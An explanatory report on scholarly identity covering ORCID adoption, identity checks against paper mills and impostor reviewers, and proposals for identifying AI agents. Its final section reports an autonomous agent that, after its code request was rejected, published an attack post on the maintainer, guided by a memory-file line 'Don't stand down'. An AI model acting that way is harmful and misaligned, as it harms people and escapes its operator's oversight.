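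*Scaling ORCID Adoption* (Habermann, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when an employer took over some of the upkeep of its staff's ORCID records. In August 2023 the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), an American non-profit with about 1,200 employees, opened a web page where staff could link their iD to the organisation and allow it to edit their record. More than 80 people did so within a few weeks, but only about 40 more did over the next seven months, despite presentations and reminder emails.

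In May 2024, UCAR's library offered to fill in the publication lists of anyone who linked their iD. The number of linked iDs started rising again and reached just over 200 by the end of the year. There was no comparison group, and UCAR had made linking a standard task for new employees in February, so the library's offer may not explain the whole increase. But the timing fits the idea that researchers respond when someone saves them work.

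Even then, only about a third of the 500 to 600 scientific and technical staff who might have an iD had linked one. The project's budget was just over $60,000, or roughly $300 for each person who linked one, but it also covered other work, such as adding iDs to UCAR's catalogues of research data.

The library added 2,276 works to staff records. Publishers and databases had supplied most of the others, with Crossref alone accounting for 34 per cent of the total. Automatic updates can therefore keep a publication list reasonably full once its owner has agreed to them. Australian institutions have taken this further. AAF, which leads the country's ORCID consortium, reported that its 44 members' systems added more than 1.69 million items to ORCID records in 2025. (An AI agent could update its own record at almost no cost, but its operator would still need a reason to register it.)

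### Do mandates solve the problem?

Requirements get people to register. Dasler and colleagues found that the use of ORCID rose in bursts that coincided with national mandates and with new links between ORCID and other systems. In Spain, the creation of new records peaked between 2014 and 2017, which Arroyo-Machado and colleagues attribute to institutional mandates. At Washington University's medical school, researchers whose grants depended on an iD got one, and the share of funding from the US National Institutes of Health going to researchers with an iD rose from 77 per cent in October 2022 to 99 per cent three years later.

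Simon Porter found the same pattern across 60 large funders. He counted researchers as having adopted ORCID if at least one of their publications linked to their iD. Between 2015 and 2019, the rate was 80 to 90 per cent among people with grants from funders in countries such as the United Kingdom, Finland, Portugal and Australia, where many funders require or strongly recommend an iD. It was 60 to 80 per cent for funders in the United States, Canada, Germany, Russia and Israel, whose policies were generally weaker or more recent. Researchers with grants also tend to publish in journals that require iDs, so funders' policies do not explain all of the adoption.

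Mandates have much less effect on whether people keep their records up to date. Simon Porter also estimated how complete each record was, by comparing the publications linked to a researcher's iD with those that Dimensions listed for the same person. Researchers with grants from these funders did no better on this measure than other researchers in their country. At Washington University, Becker Medical Library found that only 39.8 per cent of medical school faculty had a public ORCID record from which a reader could tell that they worked there. Stephen Porter warns of "ghost" profiles, which people create to satisfy a publisher or funder and then abandon.

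Some researchers with ORCID iDs have never agreed to automatic updates. In 2017, only half of those who received Crossref's emailed offer responded to it. By 2019, about 50 per cent of Chinese authors and 40 per cent of American ones had no papers from that year on their public record, even though publishers had sent their iDs to Crossref, compared with 10 per cent in Portugal. Simon Porter suggests that others either registered only to comply with a rule or wanted to keep their records private. The public data cannot show which explanation is more common, and only the first would be evidence against mandates.

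Journal requirements also have a limited effect because most publishers that signed up in 2016 agreed to require an iD only from the corresponding author, the person who handles the submission. Bordons, Moreno-Solano and González-Albo (2024), in *ORCID identifier adoption in Spanish scholarly communication*, found at least one iD on nearly 90 per cent of Spanish articles, but an iD for every author on only 14 per cent. A junior researcher who is always in the middle of the author list may have an iD for years before any journal asks for it.

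Portugal shows that researchers can keep good records even when ORCID is mandatory. Among researchers with an established publication history, it had the highest adoption rate in Simon Porter's study (67 per cent) and the most complete records (70 per cent). Its funder started early and adds data to ORCID itself, and the country has a strong national system for reporting research, so Portuguese researchers are more likely to see the information they enter reused. In the United States, the pressure to adopt ORCID came mainly from journals for years, and journals need only the iD from the record. The comparison suggests that people maintain a record when someone they depend on reads it, although it cannot separate the effect of the mandate from that of the reporting system.

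In *Researcher profile system adoption and use across discipline and rank*, a study of the University of Manitoba, Fuhr and Monnin (2024) recommend that smaller arts and humanities publishers require an ORCID iD, which would probably raise registration where it is lowest. They also suggest that ORCID make some fields compulsory, such as an affiliation, or require a minimum number of works. This would prevent completely blank records, but it would not make anyone update an affiliation after changing jobs, and a doctoral student may have no works to enter.

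ORCID has concentrated on making its records more useful and reducing the work they require. In 2025 it added 13 types of work for the arts and humanities, and its current plan includes more automation. Neither change will help the Americans in Stephen Porter's survey who had never heard of ORCID. They outnumbered those who knew about it but had not registered by more than two to one.

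## What does verifying a researcher's identity prove?

An ORCID iD does not prove that the person using it is who they claim to be, even if the record is well kept. Most journals have never tried to check. *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), a report from the publishers' association STM, attributes this to a centuries-old assumption that researchers act in good faith.

Lloyd explains how journals came to keep taking people at their word after moving online. Editorial software copied the routines of paper-based offices, and until fairly recently nobody gained much by submitting or reviewing under a false name. Paper mills do gain, because a mill that can supply both the author and the reviewer can approve its own papers.

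### Two kinds of trust

An editor might want to know whether a real, identifiable person controls the account, and how much evidence supports that person's claims, such as a post at a hospital or a list of earlier papers. STM's group treats these as separate questions, comparing the first to entering a PIN at a cash machine and the second to a credit history.

An editor can have proof of a researcher's identity without evidence of their ability, or the reverse. If a doctoral student of Maria Silva, the cardiologist, submits his first paper and proves his identity with a passport, the editor knows who he is but has no evidence that he can do research. If somebody writes from a free webmail address, signs as Maria Silva and links to her forty papers, the papers are real, but the editor has no evidence that the sender wrote them.

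The group would rather deal with the student, because the journal can use his identity to hold him to account. If he invented his data, the journal can tell his university and refuse his next submission, and he can't easily submit under another identity. If the webmail author cheats, the journal can only close an account that took two minutes to open. It may also wrongly blame Silva, whose name is on the false paper.

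This argument assumes that someone will act on the information. If the student's university ignores the journal's letter, knowing his name achieves little. The argument also supports identity checks more as a deterrent than as a way to pick out honest people. Customers who buy a place on a paper-mill article want the credit under their own names, so they would easily pass a passport check.

### What each check establishes

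Richard Northover's slides *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* compare six checks on these two points and on a third, whether anyone can impose consequences if the person cheats. (Northover coordinated the group and reused the title of its report.)

The easiest check is to confirm an email address. If Silva uses webmail, this shows only that somebody reads the mailbox. An address at her hospital is better evidence, because the hospital gave her the inbox and has a record of her activity. But it doesn't show what her job is, and it goes out of date when she leaves. Lloyd suggests that journals send a fresh code from time to time, so that former employees can't keep using old addresses.

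With institutional login, also called federated identity, the journal sends Silva to her hospital's sign-in page, and the hospital tells the journal that she has an account there. Publishers already use this system to let staff read journals their employer has paid for. They do not need to know who the reader is for this, so many institutions withhold personal details to protect privacy. The journal may therefore learn only that someone from the hospital signed in, while the hospital's log alone records who it was. That person may not be a researcher, because many institutions also give accounts to people who are not active academics. The system has labels for roles such as staff, student and alumni, but institutions do not always pass them on.

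Just as Silva's hospital confirms her job with an ORCID trust marker, a publisher can confirm a paper and a funder can confirm a grant. A marker is only as reliable as the organisation that added it. STM's group accepts that an unscrupulous organisation could confirm a false claim, but the organisation's name would appear on the entry, and ORCID can delete the data and expel the organisation. A missing marker proves very little because few institutions add them. Any markers Silva does have are worthless as evidence unless she signs in to ORCID instead of typing her iD.

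The journal would pay a company such as Veriff or Yoti to check a passport, confirming that the official document belongs to the person presenting it. This would provide strong evidence of who Silva is but none that she is a cardiologist. The group expects that such intrusive checks would deter many researchers if journals required them of everyone.

With vouching, a colleague whom the journal already trusts confirms that Silva is a genuine researcher, or the journal infers it because she often publishes with people who have no history of fraud. The group leaves open what should happen to someone who vouches for a person who later cheats. Without some penalty, a dishonest researcher could vouch for any number of friends.

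If nothing else works, an editor can call Silva by phone or video, but this takes too much staff time to do for every submission.

An account's age can add to the evidence from any of these checks. An account that has existed for years is less likely to be fraudulent than one opened last week, provided nobody has stolen it. However, judging accounts by age also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

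All these checks end when the user signs in. STM's group concedes that a system has no straightforward defence if a user deliberately lets someone else use the account. Silva could pass every check and then have a junior colleague or an AI agent write her review, and the journal would not know who had written it.

### The framework of March 2025

No single check suits everyone, so the group proposed a five-step procedure for choosing between checks. STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* announced it as a draft for consultation.

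1. Assess the risk. A corresponding author matters more than a co-author, and an editor or guest editor, who can accept many papers, matters more than a reviewer. Some subjects also attract more fraud than others.
2. Offer several ways to verify. Silva might use her hospital login, while a retired colleague might use ORCID trust markers or a passport.
3. Evaluate the evidence consistently. The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025) gives the question that publishers should ask: how confident can they be that the person, and the information the person has provided, are genuine?
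4. Act on the result. A journal might let Silva submit at once, but ask a stranger who offers to edit a special issue for more evidence.
5. Feed back what happens. If an author who passed a check turns out to be an impostor, the journal can tighten that check. Northover also wants publishers to add information for others to use, by contributing trust markers to ORCID.

The group asked publishers which kinds of fraud were most common and most serious. The top answers were fake reviewers suggested by authors, fake content, fake reviews, fraudulent applications to become a guest editor, and false co-authors. Several of these involve people who have not yet signed in to anything. An author enters the name and email address of a co-author or suggested reviewer, and the journal's system has no contact with that person until later, if at all. The group therefore recommends checking these names early,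 partly because an invented reviewer is good evidence against the author who suggested them.

The framework lets each publisher decide how much evidence is enough. This makes sense because a medical journal and an art history journal face very different risks, but it means a "verified" author at one publisher may have passed a much weaker check than one at another.

### NIST's levels

Governments have dealt with this problem by defining fixed levels. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), published by the standards institute NIST, sets out the current American levels. It is written for US federal agencies and the services that check identities for those agencies, and journals do not have to follow the guidelines.

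An identity check under the guidelines has three stages. The service first collects enough information to single out one person. It then confirms that the documents and details are genuine. Finally, it confirms that they belong to the applicant. The identity assurance level (IAL) depends on how strictly the service carries out these stages.

| Level | What the service does | Attacks it aims to limit |
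|---|---|---|
| No identity proofing | Makes no link to a real person | None |
| IAL1 | Checks basic details against reliable sources and gains some assurance that they belong to the applicant | Automated mass registration, invented people, misuse of leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | Collects more evidence and checks more strictly that the applicant is its rightful owner | Targeted attacks, simple forgery, stolen documents |
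| IAL3 | Has a trained member of staff deal with the applicant on site and record a biometric, such as a fingerprint | Advanced forgery and theft, and later denials by the applicant |

By this standard, a journal that confirms an email address has done no identity proofing, whether the address is from a university or a webmail provider. An institutional login has no fixed place in the table, because its level depends on how carefully the institution checked the person before opening the account. A remote passport check could reach the first or second level, depending on what else the service did.

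The levels measure only one of the two kinds of trust described in STM's report. Temoshok and colleagues' guidelines do not cover whether someone is suitable for a service, so a person could reach IAL3 with no research experience. A journal that adopted the levels would still need a separate way to judge academic claims.

The guidelines also cover only human beings, and exclude organisations and "non-person entities". An AI agent therefore cannot have its own assurance level under these rules, though the person who operates it can. Designers of agent credentials have to decide what a check on the operator shows about the agent.

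### Ninety-four reviewers with confirmed addresses

The non-profit platform OpenReview manages peer review for most leading AI conferences. These conferences may receive tens of thousands of papers at one deadline and have to assign a similar number of reviewers within days, so many let people volunteer through an online form. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports what OpenReview's staff found when they investigated several conferences in early 2024 and April 2025.

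Investigators uncovered 94 profiles with fake identities. A dishonest researcher had created each one to review their own papers favourably while posing as another researcher, with that person's affiliation and publications. Some had created several profiles to improve their chances. The impostors had obtained email addresses that appeared to belong to the people they were imitating, and had confirmed all 94 by clicking a link. Of these addresses, 92 were at reputable universities, and the other two used the domains of institutions that no longer existed.

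These are the records without a verified owner that STM's group had warned about. The publications were real and good enough to qualify the reviewer, so checking the publication list more closely would have made the profile more convincing. Even comparing the address with the claimed university would not have exposed the fraud.

Shah told Retraction Watch, a news site that covers scientific misconduct, that OpenReview had blocked all 94 before they did any real damage. He also estimated that about one in 200 reviewer profiles might be fake. This is a guess from experience, but we can use it to calculate roughly how much evidence a university address provides.

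Suppose a conference has 10,000 reviewer profiles, of which 50 are fake. If the fakes resemble the 94, about 49 of them have a university address. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the 9,950 genuine reviewers have one, or 7,960. The fakes then make up 49 of the 8,009 profiles with a university address, or 0.6 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent of all profiles. The organisers would have no reason to trust a profile more because of its address. This conclusion holds as long as fewer than 98 per cent of genuine reviewers have a university address.

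The calculation leaves out any would-be impostors who gave up because they had no university address, since they never created a profile. It also depends on the 94 being typical of undetected fakes. Still, the check clearly does little to stop someone determined to pass it.

Shah and colleagues consider official identity checks unfeasible for so many reviewers and do not expect them to solve the problem soon. They recommend instead linking reviewers to papers that they demonstrably submitted. An impostor would then have to take over the account that submitted those papers as well as copy the publication list. Signing in through ORCID could provide the same link if conferences recorded authors' iDs consistently. The researchers also want universities to monitor the addresses that people create under their domains, and conferences to look closely at profiles that appear just before a deadline.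 Many conferences automatically import last year's reviewers, so an undetected impostor may receive invitations for years.

### Twenty-six people who did not exist

Linking reviewers to their papers would not have stopped the paper mill described in Kersjes's *Paper Mill Use of Fake Personas to Manipulate the Peer Review Process*. Kersjes works for the publisher Springer Nature, which traced 55 articles to the mill, published in four of its mathematics journals between September 2013 and August 2020. The journals asked authors to suggest their own reviewers.

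The mill first got two invented people listed as co-authors on published articles. It then submitted papers by new invented authors and suggested the earlier ones as reviewers. Once these papers were published, their invented authors could be suggested as reviewers too. The mill's submissions rose from two in 2013 to a peak of 12 in 2016. Springer Nature eventually identified 26 invented people by asking their listed institutions, which confirmed that these people did not work there.

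Thirteen of the 26 personas became published authors. Journals sent these 13 a total of 68 invitations to review, about five each, and sent the 13 without publications 25, about two each. Kersjes concludes that a persona with a record lends credibility to new ones. The numbers fit this, but the mill was suggesting the reviewers, so it may have suggested its published personas more often. The personas also cited one another in 48 of the 55 articles, a tactic that matters more for reputation scores.

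The OpenReview impostors used real people's records, but the mill invented researchers and built real records for them. Trust markers for publications would have helped the mill, because a publisher could truthfully have confirmed that its journal had published a paper under an invented researcher's name. The mill would have found it much harder to get a trust marker for employment. Even NIST's first level aims to stop invented people. A phone call to the institution exposed the mill's invented researchers, but it came years after the first article.

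Publishers could also keep a list of known fake identities. STM's group points out that a convincing persona takes considerable effort to build, so a mill loses something valuable when it can't reuse one. But the group also expects AI to make personas easier to build, and the list is much less useful if a mill can quickly replace the ones it loses.

### Why publishers blame free email

The OpenReview cases seem to contradict a survey in STM's 2024 report. The group asked publishers how often they came across ten ways of misusing an identity, and 12 replied anonymously. Fake accounts with a free email provider were the most common. Stolen university addresses ranked eighth, and university accounts created with the help of a dishonest or compromised administrator ranked last. The group concluded that requiring everyone to confirm an institutional identity would be one defence against fraud.

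The survey is weak evidence because it relied on "best educated guesses" about past cases and produced a ranking without rates. But there are good reasons to think both findings are right.

Fraudsters usually choose the easiest method that works. Most journals accept a webmail address, so a paper mill that needs hundreds of identities has no reason to obtain university ones. A researcher who wants to pose as a particular professor needs only one address, so getting one at the professor's own university is worth the trouble.

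Publishers are also more likely to notice some methods than others. An email address made of random characters at a webmail provider looks more suspicious than one with a plausible name at a well-known university. Respondents could report only the frauds that somebody had uncovered, so the survey probably undercounts the kind that OpenReview found. That kind also didn't quite match any of the survey's ten options.

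If every journal required a university address, more fraudsters would get one, but the requirement might still be worthwhile. Lloyd argues that most fraud comes from paper mills and similar businesses, and that even a small extra cost per identity could make them unprofitable. It is less clear how large the cost would be. A Retraction Watch reader responded to the OpenReview story by citing a 2022 blog post by Nick Wise about universities that sell blocks of email addresses to outsiders.

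The second most common method in the survey was for a dishonest person to use their own email address. An identity check would not keep that person out, but it would make them easier to find afterwards.

### Who gets shut out

Strict checks also exclude honest people. Independent scholars have no institution to vouch for them, and smaller institutions may not belong to a login federation. Early-career researchers have few publications. Some people with a university address prefer not to use it, often because they work for several organisations or expect to move. Shah and colleagues found that a surprising number of suitable reviewers had no institutional email address. One reader told Retraction Watch that he lost his address when he retired, although he still reviewed papers. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers each check would exclude, and STM's group said in 2024 that this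 still needed investigation.

The usual answer is to offer alternatives, as the 2025 framework and NIST's guidelines (Temoshok and colleagues) both do. Under the NIST guidelines, a trained "trusted referee" can decide the case of an applicant who lacks the normal documents, and an "applicant reference" can vouch for someone's identity or circumstances. But the different routes must give comparable assurance overall. Journals would need a similar rule, since impostors would otherwise choose the easiest route. To be both useful and secure, a route for people without an institution must ask for something they have and an impostor cannot get.

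Checks can also drive away people who could pass them. In *Balancing Trust and Accessibility*, Heard gives the view of IEEE, a large engineering society and publisher. Heard recommends checking reviewers and editors first, because the risk of fraud is higher there, and keeping a record of earlier checks so that people don't have to repeat them. But annoying reviewers is riskier for a journal than annoying authors, who need the journal. Reviewers are usually doing it a favour, and many journals already struggle to find enough of them.

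STM's group warns that some authors would move to whichever journal had the least demanding checks, just to avoid the bother. No publisher has reported this happening. If the prediction is right, the first publisher to introduce strict checks would lose honest authors to its competitors, along with some dishonest ones. It might gain a better reputation, but probably only later. Common rules across publishers would remove the disadvantage of going first, but the framework is voluntary.

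### Vouching at arXiv

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, has gone further than most journals. Newcomers with an email address at a reputable institution could previously post without an endorsement. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed one from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). People who had already posted in the same section are exempt.

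Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, attributed the endorsement rule to a rising number of fraudulent submissions, many of them AI-generated. The rule was "mostly to try and discourage very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. Identity theft was not the main concern. An endorser has to know the author or look at the paper, but does not have to check the author's passport or the paper's results. An endorsement is therefore evidence that the author belongs to a field, but only indirect evidence of who the author is.

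Some newcomers can still be endorsed without asking anyone. According to arXiv's help page *Math Endorsement*, mathematics authors may be endorsed automatically if they have an institutional email address and have claimed a paper that a co-author already submitted. The old rule accepted an affiliation alone, without a record of authorship.

A doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor to endorse a first paper, but an independent researcher may have to write to strangers. One such researcher published *Open Letter* (2026) after a dispute with arXiv's support staff, arguing that the endorsement system puts people like the author at a structural disadvantage. According to the letter, the author disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied "we cannot make exceptions". This is one person's account, but it shows why STM's group wants more than one route.

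The rule has not stopped arXiv from growing. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reported 40,363 submissions in September 2026, a record and almost twice as many as two years earlier. On 1 October, arXiv introduced a new limit on how much any submitter can post, but submissions still rose to 42,152 that month (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

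These totals do not show that endorsement failed, because nobody knows how many papers newcomers would have sent without it or what share of the remaining papers are fraudulent. But Boboris attributes the growth in open repositories partly to authors each submitting more papers with the help of AI tools. An endorsement rule cannot affect this, because authors who have an endorsement can keep posting in the same section.

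Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, said in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that the server originally relied on "reputational risk", because its early users were professionals whose colleagues would notice their mistakes. Moderators still let most papers by established authors through unless something raises a concern, and look more closely at papers by new authors. That was a sensible use of their time when even a prolific author could write only a few papers a year. With AI tools, an established author can now get far more papers through on the same reputation.

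### How little journals had changed

In April 2026, more than a year after STM's framework came out, Lloyd wrote that "relatively little has changed to date", and a personal email address was still usually enough.

Some of the delay is technical. A few companies supply the software that most journals use, and smaller publishers cannot change it themselves. Institutional login would need adapting for submissions, and nobody has tested trust markers or passport checks enough to know how well they would work. Editors can also buy many tools that look for plagiarism, manipulated images and generated text, so spending tends to go to those first. Lloyd compares this to mopping the floor while a pipe is still leaking.

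Lloyd proposes modest changes. Journals could start by confirming every email address with a code, and could offer a simpler login or a visible badge to encourage people to add an institutional address. The OpenReview impostors would have passed both checks, but the checks would make more work for a mill that registers hundreds of webmail accounts.

STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (June 2026) listed identity verification among the tools still in development, while software that screens papers was already processing millions of submissions.

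## What does an identifier for an AI agent identify?

An ORCID iD refers to one person, who remains the same person after changing jobs, surname or field. It is harder to say what an agent's identifier refers to. An agent consists of a trained model, its instructions and tools, a memory, and one or more running copies. Its operator can replace any of these without changing the rest, and the operator and principal can change too. Whoever issues an identifier has to decide which of these changes require a new one.

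### Six things an identifier could refer to

What an AI agent's identifier should identify depends on how people want to use the identifier. In the table, a "configured agent" is a model together with its prompt (its standing instructions), tools and memory.

| The identifier refers to | What someone could do with it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The model, such as GPT-4 | Compare it with other models; find other agents that may have the same fault | Switching to a different model |
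| The version, such as GPT-4 as of 9 April 2024 | Find out whether an update caused a fault | Any further training |
| The configured agent | Compare one service with another; trace a fault to an instruction or a tool | A change to the prompt, tools or memory, if the issuer counts these |
| The running instance | Stop one faulty copy; reconstruct what it did | The end of the task; copying |
| The operator | Ask for logs; block all its agents; sue | A sale of the service; a false name |
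| The principal | Check who approved a purchase; send a bill; sue | The end of the delegation |

Suppose one customer's shopping agent floods a shop's website with faulty orders. If the shop blocks the model version, it turns away every other customer whose agent uses that version. If it blocks only the instance, the operator can start another within seconds. Blocking the operator would work better, but a large operator may also run agents for a million honest customers. The shop needs two identifiers, one for the instance and one for the operator.

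Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identity, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys (passwords for programs). When ten agents share a key, the log records that one of them deleted a file but not which one.

### How agents differ from people

Otsuka and colleagues compare human and AI identity in four respects:

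- Substrate. A person has a body. An agent has model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), a prompt and credentials, and people can change all of them.
- Persistence. A person continues through sleep and changes of role. A model may stay the same for months, but the context in which an agent works resets often.
- Verifiability. A fingerprint taken today will match next year. An agent can respond differently to identical inputs, and someone can change its configuration after a check and before it acts.
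- Legal standing. A person has rights and duties. An agent has no legal personhood and acts on authority from a person or organisation.

They conclude that nobody can build identity systems for agents by extending the ones for humans. The comparison doesn't support a conclusion that strong, at least for scholarly identifiers. ORCID doesn't collect fingerprints, and it works reasonably well for millions of people using only an email address to identify them.

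The lack of a body matters more when records conflict. If Maria Silva, the cardiologist from the earlier examples, has two ORCID iDs, both belong to the same person, and she can merge them. Algorithms that group papers by author may group hers wrongly, but there is a right answer. If one identifier was issued before an agent's model changed and another after, no fact determines whether they identify the same agent, so somebody has to make a rule for deciding.

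### Rules for copies and updates

*IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues, was an early attempt to set such rules. It compares an agent's identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which refers to one particular Boeing 747 but can also lead to information about all 747s. The proposed identifier consists of a system part and an instance part, separated by a colon. An instance covers one user and one history of interaction, so it is roughly a single chat session.

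The proposal deals with changes as follows:

- If the operator switches to another model, the system part changes.
- If someone fine-tunes the system, which means training it further on extra data, the system part changes and links back to the original.
- If a user reopens a saved session, the identifier stays the same, because earlier instructions and incidents still help to explain the agent's behaviour.
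- If a user asks for a second answer and continues the conversation from both, each branch gets its own identifier, with a link to their common ancestor.
- If someone combines two instances, the result gets a new identifier that links to both, since the originals may still be running.
- If an agent starts helpers, their identifiers link to the agent's. Police investigating a scam call could then work back from the helper that made it to the agent that ordered it.

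Users could bypass the links by pasting an old conversation into a new session. The rules also rely on a company that runs the agents and issues the identifiers. Chan and colleagues left open how the rules would work for people who run agents on their own computers.

Progress since then has been slow. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still listed instance identifiers among early-stage proposals and said it was too soon to tell whether they would be practical at scale. The IETF has also not resolved its debate over software and instance identifiers. Flanagan traces the confusion between the two to OAuth, the sign-in standard that ORCID also uses, whose client identifiers have never precisely distinguished them.

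*AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes an identifier for AI authors and lets the operator decide whether a new model calls for a new identifier. One operator might register a new AICID whenever a new frontier model comes out, while another might keep the same one because the new model barely changes its workflow. The paper suggests that the agent could also be asked.

Under this rule, Rachel So, the AI author that Vidal and Monperrus helped to create, could have kept the same AICID when its system was completely replaced. This is convenient for operators but makes AICIDs hard to compare, because one might cover a single model's papers and another several years of different systems. The public record must list the model and version, which would help if operators kept it up to date, but researchers' neglect of their ORCID records suggests that many operators would not.

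### Identifiers within a domain

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, set out these ideas formally. They start from a domain, meaning a setting in which identifiers have a definite meaning, such as a trading platform. Each agent x in domain d has attributes, and val(a, x) stands for the value of attribute a for agent x. A value may be missing because the attribute does not apply or because the agent withholds it. The main definitions are:

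- An identifier is an attribute i for which every agent has a value, and for which val(i, x) ≠ val(i, y) whenever x and y are different agents.
- A partial identifier is any other attribute with a value that two or more agents share.
- A partial identity is the full set of pairs (a, v) that describe one agent in one domain.
- A profile is the identifier plus whichever partial identifiers the agent discloses on a given occasion.
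- A total identity is the collection of an agent's partial identities from every domain, each labelled with its domain.

Two trading agents that use the same model have the same model hash, a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The hash is therefore a partial identifier. A regulator can use it to find which agents to check after someone finds a fault in the model, but not to distinguish between the two agents. An auditor who wants to know only who owns an agent could receive a profile containing the agent's identifier and the owner's.

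The definitions require different agents to have different identifiers, but they do not specify how to tell whether there are two agents or one. If somebody copies an agent along with its private key, either the two copies count as one agent or the identifier is no longer unique. The attribute values are also undated. When an operator replaces the model, the hash changes but the identifier stays the same, and the definitions do not specify how much else could change before the agent became a different one.

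Ramil and colleagues try to detect operators who secretly change the model. Outsiders cannot recompute the hash, because operators keep the weights private, so the framework monitors the agent's behaviour instead. In their example, an agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. An alarm goes off when a response time differs from the norm by three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so 280 milliseconds would trigger it but 230 would not. A slow network could cause a false alarm, and a replacement model that behaved much like the original would go undetected.

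### A dataset paper in three weeks

Suppose Silva hires a company's agent to turn 10,000 patient records into a public dataset and to draft the paper describing it. Silva is the principal and the company is the operator. She will sign the paper as its author.

For the first ten days, one instance uses one model, so almost any identifier would work. Silva is responsible to the journal for any mistake in the draft, and the company is responsible to Silva under their contract.

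On day 11, the company replaces the model but keeps the prompt, tools and notes. Under Chan and colleagues' rules, the identifier changes. In Ramil and colleagues' framework, the agent keeps its identifier and gets a new model hash. With an AICID, the company can choose whether to keep the identifier.

The same people are still responsible, but Silva needs to know about the change because the two models may have treated missing values differently. If the identifier stayed the same and nobody recorded the new model, she could not tell which model had handled which records. If the agent got a new identifier with no link to the old one, two unrelated agents would appear to have worked on the paper.

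On day 15 the agent starts forty helpers and gives each of them 250 records. Helper 17 reads patients' heights in inches as if they were centimetres. By the evening all forty have finished and no longer exist. If the identifier covered only the whole service, Silva could learn only that the service had made an error somewhere. If helper 17 had its own identifier, linked to a log of its work, she could find the 250 wrong records without rechecking the other 9,750. Nobody can hold the helper to account, so the company is responsible for the mistake, and Silva is still responsible for the paper.

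On day 20 the company sells the service. The buyer keeps the name, the model and the prompt, so the agent's identifier probably stays the same. Two months later a reader notices that some patients' recorded heights are implausibly low. The agent's record now lists the buyer, which probably has the logs but was not running the agent when the error happened. Which company has to pay depends on the terms of the sale and the law that applies.

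The record would help more if it listed each operator with dates. Vidal and Monperrus require only one date field, for when the operator created the AICID. In Ramil and colleagues' framework, a delegation has a start and an end, but ownership has neither. Both proposals also tie the agent to a human, who may be an employee with no connection to the service after the sale. The buyer would also need to replace the agent's private key, since the seller could have kept a copy.

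Silva's ORCID iD is the only identifier in the example that is certain to last all three weeks. The journal can use it to identify her as the person to ask about the heights, but she needs other information to work out which ones to correct.

### Could agents have versions, as datasets do?

Datasets and software may be a better model for agents than people are. The repository Zenodo, for example, gives each version of a dataset its own DOI and the whole series another DOI that leads to the latest version. Researchers cite the exact version when they need to reproduce a result, and the series when they want to mention the dataset in general.

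Silva's agent could have one general identifier, with version 1 for the first model and version 2 for its replacement. She could then see that the service was the same but the model had changed. Users could compare the two versions' error rates, which a single lifelong identifier would mix together. Version numbers would not settle whether version 2 should inherit version 1's reputation. Chan and colleagues' proposal allows something similar, since it could link an identifier to incidents involving one dated version of GPT-4 or all dated versions.

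The comparison with datasets works less well for memory, because a dataset stays fixed until someone publishes a new version, while an agent may rewrite its own notes every day. If each rewrite counted as a new version, Silva's agent would have 21 versions in three weeks, and the helpers' notes would add more. If only changes to the model, prompt and tools counted, it would have two versions, but agents with the same version number could behave very differently because they remembered different things.

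Copies are another problem. Two copies of a dataset can share a DOI because they are interchangeable, but two copies of an agent start to differ as soon as they get different tasks. Agents can also branch and merge, whereas versions of a dataset usually follow one another in a line.

An agent's version is also harder to check than a dataset's. Anyone who downloads a dataset can compare its hash with the published one, but someone who uses an agent over the internet has to trust the operator to report the right version. Operators do not always keep their documents current. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system card, the document that describes the system and its risks.

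Versioned identifiers therefore seem well suited to changes that an operator makes deliberately, such as a new model or prompt. Tracing what a particular copy did would also require instance identifiers and logs. Versioned identifiers also do not identify who is responsible. The closer scholarly precedent for that is still the identifier for a person or an organisation.

### An agent whose operator nobody could find

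In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun used a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun to propose a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. The agent then published a 1,100-word post attacking him.

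Shambaugh described the dispute in a series of posts, beginning with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Most of what is known comes from him, but the agent acted in public, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) identified the account and the code request on the day of the first post. Willison also concluded that the agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run autonomous agents on their own computers.

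It was always clear which agent was involved, because it had a name, an account and a blog. Shambaugh worked out from its GitHub activity that it had been active for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack eight hours in, but none of this led to its owner. The Shamblog records that he asked whoever ran the agent to come forward, anonymously if they liked, and to prove they ran it by posting a unique key on one of its accounts. The key would have shown that they controlled the account without revealing who they were.

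The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. They called the agent a "social experiment" and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. They had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

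An identifier for the model would therefore have led to several companies, each with part of the record. A set of text files lasted from one session to the next. The agent read them each time it started and could also edit them. One file contained the instruction "Don't stand down", and the operator did not know when that line had appeared. A dated version history of the files could have shown when, and perhaps whether the operator or the agent had added it.

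The answer affects who is to blame. In The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without instructions, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. With the operator's name, he would have known whom to question or sue, but he would still have needed the agent's logs to find out which explanation was right.

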